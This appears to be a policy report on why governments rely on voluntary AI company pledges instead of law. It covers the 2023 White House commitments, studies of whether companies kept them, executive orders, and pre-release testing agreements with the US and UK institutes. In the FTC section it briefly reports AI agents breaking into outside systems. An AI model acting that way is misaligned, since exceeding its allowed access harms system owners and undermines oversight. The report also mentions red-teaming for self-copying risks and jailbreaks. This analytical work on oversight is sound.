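# Why governments rely on voluntary AI company commitments instead of legislation

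## What a voluntary AI commitment is and how it differs from law

A voluntary AI commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that a company makes to a government and that no law requires it to make or keep. Since 2023, several governments have responded to the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, mainly by collecting such promises. On July 21, 2023, executives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to the first prominent set, which covered testing, security and public trust. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Other companies made pledges at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and on September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Binding rules, meaning duties that are set by statute or regulation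 and that a public body can enforce, have mostly come later than the pledges or not at all.

"Voluntary" here means only that there is no legal duty. Lawyers class pledges as soft law, meaning written norms that are meant to guide conduct but that no court will enforce as law. Furchtgott-Roth and Arner (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Artificial Regulation*, argued that the 2023 agreement was not voluntary, since the White House planned it and may have offered concessions to companies that signed and threatened those that hesitated. They gave no evidence of threats, though some pressure is plausible. Even so, companies that did not take part broke no law. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the 2026 signing but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

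### Forms that resemble a pledge

A company's own policy is the closest thing to a pledge, but no government is a party to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, is a safety framework, a published document that sets out which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a sequence that starts with such policies, moves to pledges to governments, and ends in regulation if the practices prove workable. He cites aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before the government wrote them into rules.

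Under a testing agreement, a developer gives a government body access to a model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft have all submitted models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, as the law firm Taft notes in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. As with a pledge, the developer can decline, but if it agrees, the government can examine the model itself, not only the developer's statements about it.

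Executive orders cause more confusion because some bind companies and others do not. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and it binds companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency power over them. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued in October, drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of powerful models to report on their training runs, how they protected the models, and the results of red-teaming, which is testing that imitates an attacker to find flaws. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had promised red-teaming in July, and the October order gave the government a legal basis for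 demanding the results.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the same legal form but imposes no such duty. Developers may choose to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

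The last two forms rest on legislation. Companies can follow a statute-backed code of practice to show that they meet duties the statute already imposes, as with the EU's code for general-purpose models under its AI Act. A statute such as California's SB 53 creates the duties directly. The table roughly ranks one example of each form by legal force, from weakest to strongest.

| Form and example | Who wrote it | Who can check it | What follows a breach | Who can withdraw it |
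|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The company | The company; outsiders see what it publishes | Criticism, perhaps a deception claim | The company |
| Pledge: White House Accord, 2026 | The White House and the signatories | An outside auditor working with the company | Criticism, perhaps a deception claim | Each signatory |
| Testing agreement: CAISI | The agency and the developer | CAISI, for the models it receives | Testing stops | Either side |
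| Executive order: 14110, 2023 | The president | The Commerce Department, from company reports | Penalties under the Defense Production Act | Any later president |
| Code backed by statute: EU code of practice | Independent experts whom the EU convened | The EU's AI Office | Fines for breaching the Act itself | A company can leave the code but not the Act |
| Statute: California's SB 53 | The state legislature | State authorities | Civil penalties that the attorney general can seek | The legislature, or Congress by preemption (a federal law overriding state law) |

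These instruments are hard to rank. CAISI can check more under a testing agreement than anyone can under a pledge, yet a developer that walks away from either faces no fine. The binding order of 2023 was also less durable than the pledges companies made that year. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, while nobody undid the pledges, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* A president cannot repeal a company's promise, but the surviving pledges put little pressure on the companies because the White House had set up no mechanism to monitor what they did. Wang and colleagues searched public documents for 16 signatories and found evidence for only 53% of the promised actions on average. The companies may have taken some of the other actions without disclosing them, since they had not promised to publish proof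 of most items.

The 2026 accord goes a step further than the 2023 pledges on verification, because its signatories agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single test method. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) distinguishes review, which lets a government learn about a model, from accountability, which also needs standards, independent evaluation and a way to compare a company's conduct with its stated commitments.

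Secrecy makes that comparison harder still. The White House met AI companies in August 2026 to settle how it would handle frontier models, but kept the resulting framework private, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). The following month, a group of organisations asked for its release in *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), arguing that Congress could not sensibly write guardrails without seeing the administration's own. An arrangement that outsiders cannot read is not a public promise, and is closer to a testing agreement than to a pledge.

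### When breaking a promise has legal consequences

Older, general laws can give a pledge some indirect force. In the United States, the main one is Section 5 of the FTC Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency. The law firm Reed Smith explains in *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) that deception under the Act means a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

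Four days after the 2023 announcement, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023) applied this law to the pledges. The companies had made the pledges publicly, and several had repeated them on their own websites. The FTC can act against a company that breaks a promise made to consumers in any medium, including a promise to follow voluntary principles. It had often acted against companies that falsely claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for moving EU citizens' data to the United States, and it had also challenged false claims about following advertising codes. Loose wording does not fully protect a company, because the FTC looks at the net impression on an ordinary consumer. State attorneys general have nearly identical powers.

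Furchtgott-Roth and Arner doubted that any of this would persuade a sceptical judge, since the FTC was not a party to the agreement and had no statutory power over its content. The first objection seems mistaken to me, because a deception case depends on a false statement to consumers, not on the agency being a party to an agreement. The second is stronger, because the FTC can hold a company to what it said but cannot add a safeguard it left out.

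Other limits matter more in practice. Much of the 2023 text uses verbs like "developing" and "prioritizing" and sets no deadlines. Consumer law also requires a statement to be material, meaning likely to affect what a consumer does. A promise to guard model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, probably matters very little to someone choosing a chatbot, though it matters a great deal for national security. Wang and colleagues also found less evidence of companies fulfilling this promise than any other, with an average score of 17% and 11 of the 16 companies at zero. Companies can also withdraw their promises. Wildeford notes that in 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, citing competition and geopolitics. If a company openly renounces a pledge before acting against it, it is hard to argue that it deceived anyone.

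The FTC's willingness to bring such cases also varies. Holland & Knight (2026) describes the agency as narrowing enforcement theories that might impede AI innovation while keeping its power over deceptive claims. In comments on an FTC proposal about AI companies that covertly steer their systems' answers, the International Center for Law & Economics doubted that the companies' public statements were definite enough to support a case. That proposal concerns accuracy rather than safety, but a vaguely worded safety pledge would raise the same difficulty. Most FTC privacy cases have ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to test the theory.

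The closest thing to a test of whether consumer protection law can enforce voluntary commitments began in the autumn of 2026. After a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and others for unfair and deceptive practices. The investigation covers harm from rogue systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, and on October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI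 in October, but they accuse it of misleading parents about ChatGPT, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. Press accounts of the suits and the FTC's demands do not mention promises to the White House.

Negligence law can also give voluntary commitments legal force. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do, so a practice that many companies have promised and adopted can become the standard for judging a company that skipped it. Wildeford takes this argument from work by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung on tort law and frontier AI. The risk of liability gives companies a reason to keep up with their peers. But negligence law applies only after someone has suffered harm and can trace it to the company, which makes it a poor fit for the catastrophic risks that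 many pledges address.

### Relying on pledges

A government relies on voluntary pledges for a particular issue when it holds or announces pledges on that issue and no binding rule covers it. The definition applies to each issue separately because no government relies on pledges for everything. In the United States, for example, existing law covered fake calls. When a political consultant used a cloned voice of Biden to discourage voters in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under a 1991 law on robocalls. But the federal government has only pledges on whether developers test new models for dangerous capabilities before release.

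Governments' general powers blur this distinction a little. On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed his voluntary order, his administration used export controls in response to the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's latest models, BBB National Programs reports. The controls were compulsory and dealt with the same matter that the order left to cooperation. But when officials use a power case by case, developers can't know in advance what they must do, so this report doesn't count such powers as binding rules on testing.

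Having no law yet also differs from choosing not to have one. The 2023 pledges were meant to fill a gap. The companies said they would keep their commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the Biden administration said it would pursue bipartisan legislation. In 2026 the White House chose a voluntary approach over a mandatory one. It considered an order with 90 days of mandatory testing, scrapped it, and signed the voluntary version, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. That choice may not be permanent, because section 3(c) cannot stop Congress from legislating, and the signatories of the September accord left open that its measures might later become law. Since many governments say "not yet" for years, it is more useful to look at whether a government had a draft and the power to adopt it, and what it then did.

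### Five explanations and a test for them

Governments may accept voluntary commitments while they lack regulatory capacity (the staff, money, technical knowledge and legal access needed to write, check and enforce rules). They may want a law but fail to pass one because too many veto players (people or bodies whose agreement a law needs) stand in the way. They may accept the innovation race argument that binding rules would slow the country's AI industry and let rivals take the lead. They may value the announcement itself, which lets politicians engage in credit claiming (trying to appear responsible for something voters like) and gives the hosts of an international meeting a summit deliverable (a result prepared for them to announce). Or they may want to influence companies abroad that their own laws cannot easily reach.

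All five explanations sound plausible, and it is easy to pick whichever suits a particular government. A useful explanation must predict which governments will legislate and which will not, and wrong predictions count against it. If capacity is the obstacle, governments with the strongest technical staff should legislate first, and a government that builds a good testing institute but still passes no law is a problem for the explanation. If veto players are the obstacle, a government with a secure majority should have passed a law.

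The race argument implies that the country where the leading companies have their headquarters should be the most reluctant to legislate, because it has the most to lose. The argument from reach abroad implies that this country should be the most willing, because its statutes bind those companies directly. The credit-claiming explanation is the hardest to test, because a politician can also claim credit for signing a statute. It becomes testable only if it predicts timing, with pledges clustering around summits and scandals and interest in a bill fading after the pledges are announced.

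There are few cases, perhaps a dozen governments that matter, and several causes can operate at once. If a cause predicts the wrong outcome in one case, it may still have been present but was not decisive there. Officials' stated reasons are weak evidence, since a minister who fears a lobby is unlikely to say so. Comparisons that hold most factors fixed are stronger evidence. For example, California and the US federal government face the same companies, models and foreign rivals, but only California has passed a frontier AI law.

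## The 2023 White House commitments

### How the White House obtained the promises

On May 4, 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google at the White House, and President Biden dropped in. According to the White House readout (2023), they discussed how open the companies were about their systems, how to check that the systems were safe, and how to protect them from attackers. The chief executives agreed that safeguards needed more work and promised to keep talking to the administration.

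In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before, a reporter pointed out that the European Union was moving faster and asked whether the meeting was a first step toward requesting a law. An anonymous official answered that the administration did not see this as a race and that the president wanted Congress to act. Another reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official replied that the companies had an important responsibility, and that the White House wanted to discuss how they would fulfil the pledges many had already made.

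The talks that followed took eleven weeks, and the companies helped shape the text they signed. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* describes a long back-and-forth between them and the White House. The administration also consulted 20 other governments, according to the July fact sheet preserved in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

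Seven companies announced their promises on July 21. Eight more joined on September 12: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their businesses varied, with Nvidia mainly selling chips and Palantir and Salesforce mainly selling software to organisations. Cohere is Canadian and Stability AI is British, so the White House obtained promises from foreign firms without having to settle whether American law applied to them. Apple joined in July 2024, shortly before it released Apple Intelligence.

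### The eight promises

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments under the headings of safety, security and trust. The first is to red-team models, using both the company's own staff and outside experts. For major public releases, the companies promised to give significant attention to five areas:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
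- cyber capabilities
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

The second commitment is to share information about risks with other companies and governments, through a forum that the companies would set up or join.

The two security commitments are more concrete. Companies promised to protect the weights of unreleased models by giving access only to staff who need it, running a programme to detect insider threats, and storing the weights in a secure environment. They also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, or to add AI systems to their existing bug bounty programmes.

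Under the heading of trust, the companies agreed to develop watermarks or other ways of tracing AI-generated audio and images, and tools for checking whether their own systems had produced a given item. This did not cover text. They agreed to publish reports on the capabilities, limits and safety testing of significant new models. They also agreed to prioritise research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The last commitment required little of the companies because they already hoped to sell such systems.

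Officials described the promises in stronger terms than the text supports. The July fact sheet announced testing of AI systems "before their release", and Biden spoke of companies making the results of their assessments public. The red-teaming commitment itself sets no deadline, although the reporting commitment implies testing before launch by mentioning a model's fitness for deployment. Companies also agreed to publish evaluations of dangerous capabilities only to the extent that they could do so responsibly. That exception is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could be dangerous, but the companies decide when it applies.

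### Which models the promises covered, and for how long

The scope clause determined which models the commitments covered, and the White House rewrote it within two months. In July, commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". The clause listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of models already on the market, so these commitments did not cover any product then on sale.

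It is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the date of each new release. If it means July 2023, the clause covers nearly every leading model released since then. If it means the release date, a company whose models always rank just behind its strongest rival's could keep releasing models that the clause does not require it to red-team.

The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), compares a new model with the same company's most advanced existing model. This made more sense for the new signatories, because Cohere or Stability AI might never have released anything more powerful than GPT-4 and could have signed the July wording while taking on very few obligations for their models. But the new wording excludes a company's cheaper or smaller models, even if millions of people use them. The September text does not specify whether the first seven companies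 moved to the new scope.

The September version also added qualifications. Companies would red-team and share information in ways consistent with privacy laws and their contracts, and would examine the five risk areas "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A new preamble recognised that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI. Some of these changes made sense for a group that included a chipmaker, but they also gave each signatory more room to decide that a promise did not apply to it.

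Both versions of the commitments remain in force until regulations cover substantially the same issues. They have no expiry date, and nobody is assigned to decide when a regulation is similar enough. The clause does not specify American regulations, so a company could argue that the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53 has already released it from some of its promises. The wording shows that the signatories and the White House expected law to replace the commitments, but it set no deadline.

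### Why officials took pledges first

Officials consistently presented the pledges as a temporary measure. The July text calls them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Biden called the commitments real and concrete but said that managing the risks would require new laws, regulations and oversight. The White House's September fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes them as a bridge to government action.

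The White House sought voluntary commitments mainly for speed. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) reported in June that the approach came partly from concern that regulation would move too slowly for the technology. According to Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023), some senior officials considered the first wave of generative AI products reckless, and the White House hoped the pledges would help it get ahead of the problem.

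Officials also had social media in mind. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told reporters that the technology industry had made a mistake a decade earlier by fending off oversight and legislation, and that the "bridge to regulation" for AI needed to be sturdy. That lesson could equally support legislation instead of voluntary commitments, since the absence of binding rules had let social media companies act as they chose.

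The administration also said it needed more legal power. White House chief of staff Jeff Zients said Biden would ask Congress for more authority and resources to monitor and regulate the industry (Axios, *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority*, 2023). He told NPR that the White House would use every lever it had to enforce the commitments, but that "we do need legislation" (Michigan Public, 2023). According to the same report, there was no exact plan for holding companies to their commitments.

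Speed is a strong reason to choose voluntary commitments over a statute, since Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law, but a weaker reason to choose them over executive action. The companies announced their pledges 78 days after the May meeting, and Biden signed his executive order 101 days later, so the pledges saved about three months. However, the order could use only powers that Congress had already granted, and officials had probably learned from the negotiations what they could reasonably ask companies to report.

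Officials may also have had reasons they were less keen to discuss. In Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, was asked which commitments had been hardest to get. She began by saying it was fortunate that so many leading AI companies were American. According to The Washington Times (2023), the administration wanted the public to see it acting while Congress debated. Neither proves a motive, but both are compatible with the official account, since a stopgap can also be good publicity and avoid upsetting a valuable industry.

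Critics mostly objected to relying on pledges alone. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the pledges a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation (CNAS, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). O'Brien and Miller's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* pointed out that the text called for outside oversight without naming who would audit the systems or hold the companies accountable. Biden said Democratic congressional leaders Chuck Schumer and Hakeem Jeffries were making AI legislation a top bipartisan priority. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments* quoted an official as saying the pledges would change what companies did "in some cases", which implies that in others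 the companies were promising what they already did.

### The executive order and its repeal

Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, was the first part of the promised follow-up. Its reporting requirement for developers of the largest models made parts of three pledges legally binding, but the companies' other promises stayed voluntary. No one treated the order as the regulation that would end the pledges, and the White House added another signatory nine months later.

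The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024), which announced Apple's signing, described how the executive order built on the pledges. By then, federal agencies reported that they had completed every action due within 270 days of the order. They had made more than 200 AI-related hires, and the new US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of models. FedScoop noted that agencies had not made all of their completed work public.

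Much of this increased what the government knew and could test, which matters for any later law. But the guidelines told developers how they could manage risks without requiring them to do so. The pledges were described as "only a first step" in July 2023, and by a year later the White House was calling them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation". Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House’s AI commitments* (2024) reported that experts still doubted promises that could not be enforced.

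The commitments remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025. By their own terms they should still apply, because no federal regulation has replaced them. But the administration that had collected them was gone, and it had not assigned any office to follow up with the companies.

### What the companies did

The first assessments came a year after the July signing. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracks AI companies' safety work, judged that most companies had technically met most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta had bug bounties that excluded important problems such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves,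 although the commitments named that risk. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be an earlier warning of self-copying. Several people interviewed still thought the pledges had been a good start because they were quick and flexible and let policymakers see how possible rules worked in practice.

Wang and colleagues then made a much more systematic attempt. They broke the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using words from the White House text, and scored every company yes or no on each. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363 (about 76%). The full team discussed the rest. They accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by December 31, 2024. For indicators about models, they assessed each company's flagship model.

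OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. The average was 53%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the September group. Average scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
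|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 35% | Seven companies showed internal red-teaming; only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Information sharing | 53% | All 16 got credit for joining a government-run consortium; only two had agreements to share non-public information with the government |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero; only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats |
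| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% | Half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically |
| Public reporting | 64% | Every company reported capabilities; five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | Vague wording, so the researchers gave credit for modest steps |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the item on helping citizens understand AI |

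The paper gives two average scores for model weight security, 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which has a zero in the text but full marks in the score tables. The lower figure is consistent with the paper's statement that no company got full marks. The choice between them changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

The scores measure what companies disclosed, not whether they kept their promises, and companies have good security reasons to say little about how they protect model weights. Still, at least one company had public evidence for every one of the 30 items except the one on citizens, which suggests that many of the other companies could have disclosed more. Silence matters most on public reporting, where it can itself be a breach, because that was the only commitment that required companies to publish anything.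 The finding that only five companies published safety evaluations is therefore more serious than the lower score for protecting weights. However, a company whose flagship model fell outside the scope clause may not have been required to publish a report.

Other scores are probably too generous, because a company can get a yes on an indicator without doing the work well. OpenAI received full marks for outside reporting of flaws, although a Transformer article a few months earlier had criticised its bug bounty for excluding problems with its models. OpenAI may have improved the programme in between, but a lenient reading of the text would produce the same score. Companies' own summaries are not much help either. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as information sharing, which the researchers rejected because the pledge covered more than public disclosure.

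The study can't show what the pledges changed, because it covers only companies that signed, at one point in time, with no comparison with similar companies that stayed out and no measurement from before July 2023. The researchers think the first group more likely scored higher because its existing practices already fitted the text than because signing early gave it longer to improve. Even the September group had had more than 15 months. Four of the seven companies in the first group also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, in the month they signed. If companies signed early because they were already doing much of what they pledged, a high score is weak evidence that the pledge worked.

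The White House did not monitor the commitments, but it could have collected better evidence with little effort. The researchers suggest that each company could have published a report six months after signing, explaining what it had done for each promise and what had changed as a result. Anthropic later published a page matching its commitments to its actions, which outsiders can at least check item by item. The administration did somewhat better in 2024, when it obtained pledges against AI-generated sexual images and gave companies such as Meta and Microsoft different tasks suited to their platforms.

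The study's evidence ends less than a month before Trump rescinded Biden's order, so it covers only the period when the administration that had asked for the commitments was in office and its reporting rules were in force. Companies had more reason to show what they were doing during that period than afterwards.

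## Limited technical capacity as a reason not to legislate

Ministers who prefer pledges often say that they don't yet know enough to write a good law. The argument has four premises. Developers know much more about their models than any government does. A legislature needs much of that knowledge to write rules that work. The technology changes faster than a legislature can pass or amend a statute. Companies that cooperate willingly will give officials access to their models within months, while a law requiring access would take years. If these are all true, a government should accept promises now, learn from the companies, and decide whether to legislate once it understands what it would be regulating.

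### Sunak's question

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". Rishi Sunak, then the UK's prime minister, gave the speech in October 2023, a week before he hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He said that only the developers were testing their models for safety, that even they did not always know what the models might become capable of, and that competition gave them a reason to hurry. His alternative to legislation was to build expertise inside the state. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute, which became AISI. He added that the companies had already trusted the UK with "privileged access" to their models.

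Lack of understanding was Sunak's second reason, though. He first called the refusal to rush "a point of principle", because Britain believed in innovation and would always presume in favour of encouraging it. He then introduced his question about laws with "in any case". He gave both reasons again when he answered questions about regulation the same day, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. A government with this principle would have had reason to wait even if it had understood AI perfectly, so the speech is only moderate evidence that lack of understanding held the UK back.

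Sunak also did not indicate how much understanding would be enough to legislate. He said that developers did not fully understand their models either. A state that waits for knowledge nobody has will wait indefinitely. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view "overly bleak" and said it ignored a great deal of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. But Sunak was also worried about weapons and loss of control, which research on social harms addresses less. Another Oxford academic, in responses published by the University of Oxford (2023), treated a lack of information as a possible reason to regulate, arguing that regulation might be necessary if those who held the data would not share it.

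### What the public testers have to work with

AISI grew quickly. In May 2024 it had just over 30 staff in London, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government awarded it £240 million in 2025 and that its annual budget of about £66 million makes it the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. On October 24, 2026, the government promised a further £120 million, nearly two years' spending at the current rate, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Most of AISI's job offers are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, including an allowance for technical skills, which is far below what the leading developers pay experienced researchers.

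CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press report from November 2026. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director. CAISI has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report informally to a White House office, which could bring the agency more money or put political pressure on its findings. The agency is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

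Some of the agency's tools now come from industry. In October 2026 Scale AI, which signed the White House pledges in 2023, released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the agency, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Developers clearly know more than public testers, and they spend billions of dollars a year on work that the testers can only sample. But the size of this gap is partly a political choice, since a government that gives its testers $10 million a year limits what they can learn.

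A regulator doesn't have to match the industry's spending. La Nación compares AI testing with the work of the US road safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and sets national standards, all without making cars. The comparison doesn't hold for testing before release, because the agency can buy a car from a dealer but nobody can buy a model that its developer has not released. At that stage, a small team with early access can learn more than a large one without it.

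### Testing by agreement

Governments have obtained that access through testing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign with CAISI, in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has similar voluntary arrangements with the major developers. Before a release, the institute's staff run their own tests for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards. They work with the developer on improvements and, according to the institute, inform policymakers in the UK and allied governments about what models can do. The developer decides what to change and when to release, and neither CAISI nor AISI can order a delay.

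A government can test a model that is already on sale without an agreement. The first results AISI published, in May 2024, came from five publicly available models. An agreement lets officials learn about a danger earlier, while the developer can still do something about it and before criminals have the same model.

The fourth premise of the capacity argument has good support. The UK had access to unreleased models within a year or so of ChatGPT's launch, and no legislature has passed a frontier AI law that quickly. That access came more from testing agreements than from public pledges, since Wang and colleagues found such agreements at only two of the companies that signed pledges in 2023.

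### The executive order of June 2026

Trump's June order was meant to make the US government's early access more systematic. In April, Anthropic had announced that it was limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This alarmed officials in an administration that had wanted as little regulation as possible, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). In May, Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier, 90-day version of the order. He said he worried that it would weaken American companies' lead over China, and did not claim that agencies lacked the skill to carry out the reviews.

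Section 3 of the White House order gave officials 60 days to set up the system, including a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask for that decision while it is still building the model. If the model qualifies, the developer can open it to the 30-day review, under terms that protect its intellectual property. The government and the developer then jointly choose which partners get early access, with the aim of strengthening critical infrastructure such as power and banking systems.

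The order covers less than its title suggests because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. The order also never mentions CAISI and gives CAISI's parent institute only a consulting role, so it builds expertise mainly in security agencies that work in secret.

The selection of partners also attracted criticism. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that this kind of provision could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The Defense Department had already labelled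 Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. A company in that position may not feel free to decline a voluntary review.

It is hard to judge how well the system has worked. Officials met the August 1 deadline, but the White House kept the framework private and would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the administration nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even say whether one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and that the process was "productive", but he has an interest in saying so, and there is little other public evidence of what the reviews have found.

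### How the UK lost some access and regained it

Voluntary access to AI models can easily lapse. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

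Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The June order follows similar reasoning, putting the US government ahead of other trusted partners.

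On October 11 the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the decision, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The loss of Mythos 5.1 is well established because AISI's director confirmed it in writing. Politico and Bloomberg both reported the request from Washington, but those reports relied on unnamed sources. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that UK ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. It is also unclear whether the request explains the loss of Mythos 5.1, as Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation.

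AISI still did some testing, including of GPT-6 Astra before that model's release in early September. Washington reportedly asked for American review to come first, which is milder than a ban on foreign testing, but a short delay can use up all the time a tester has before a launch.

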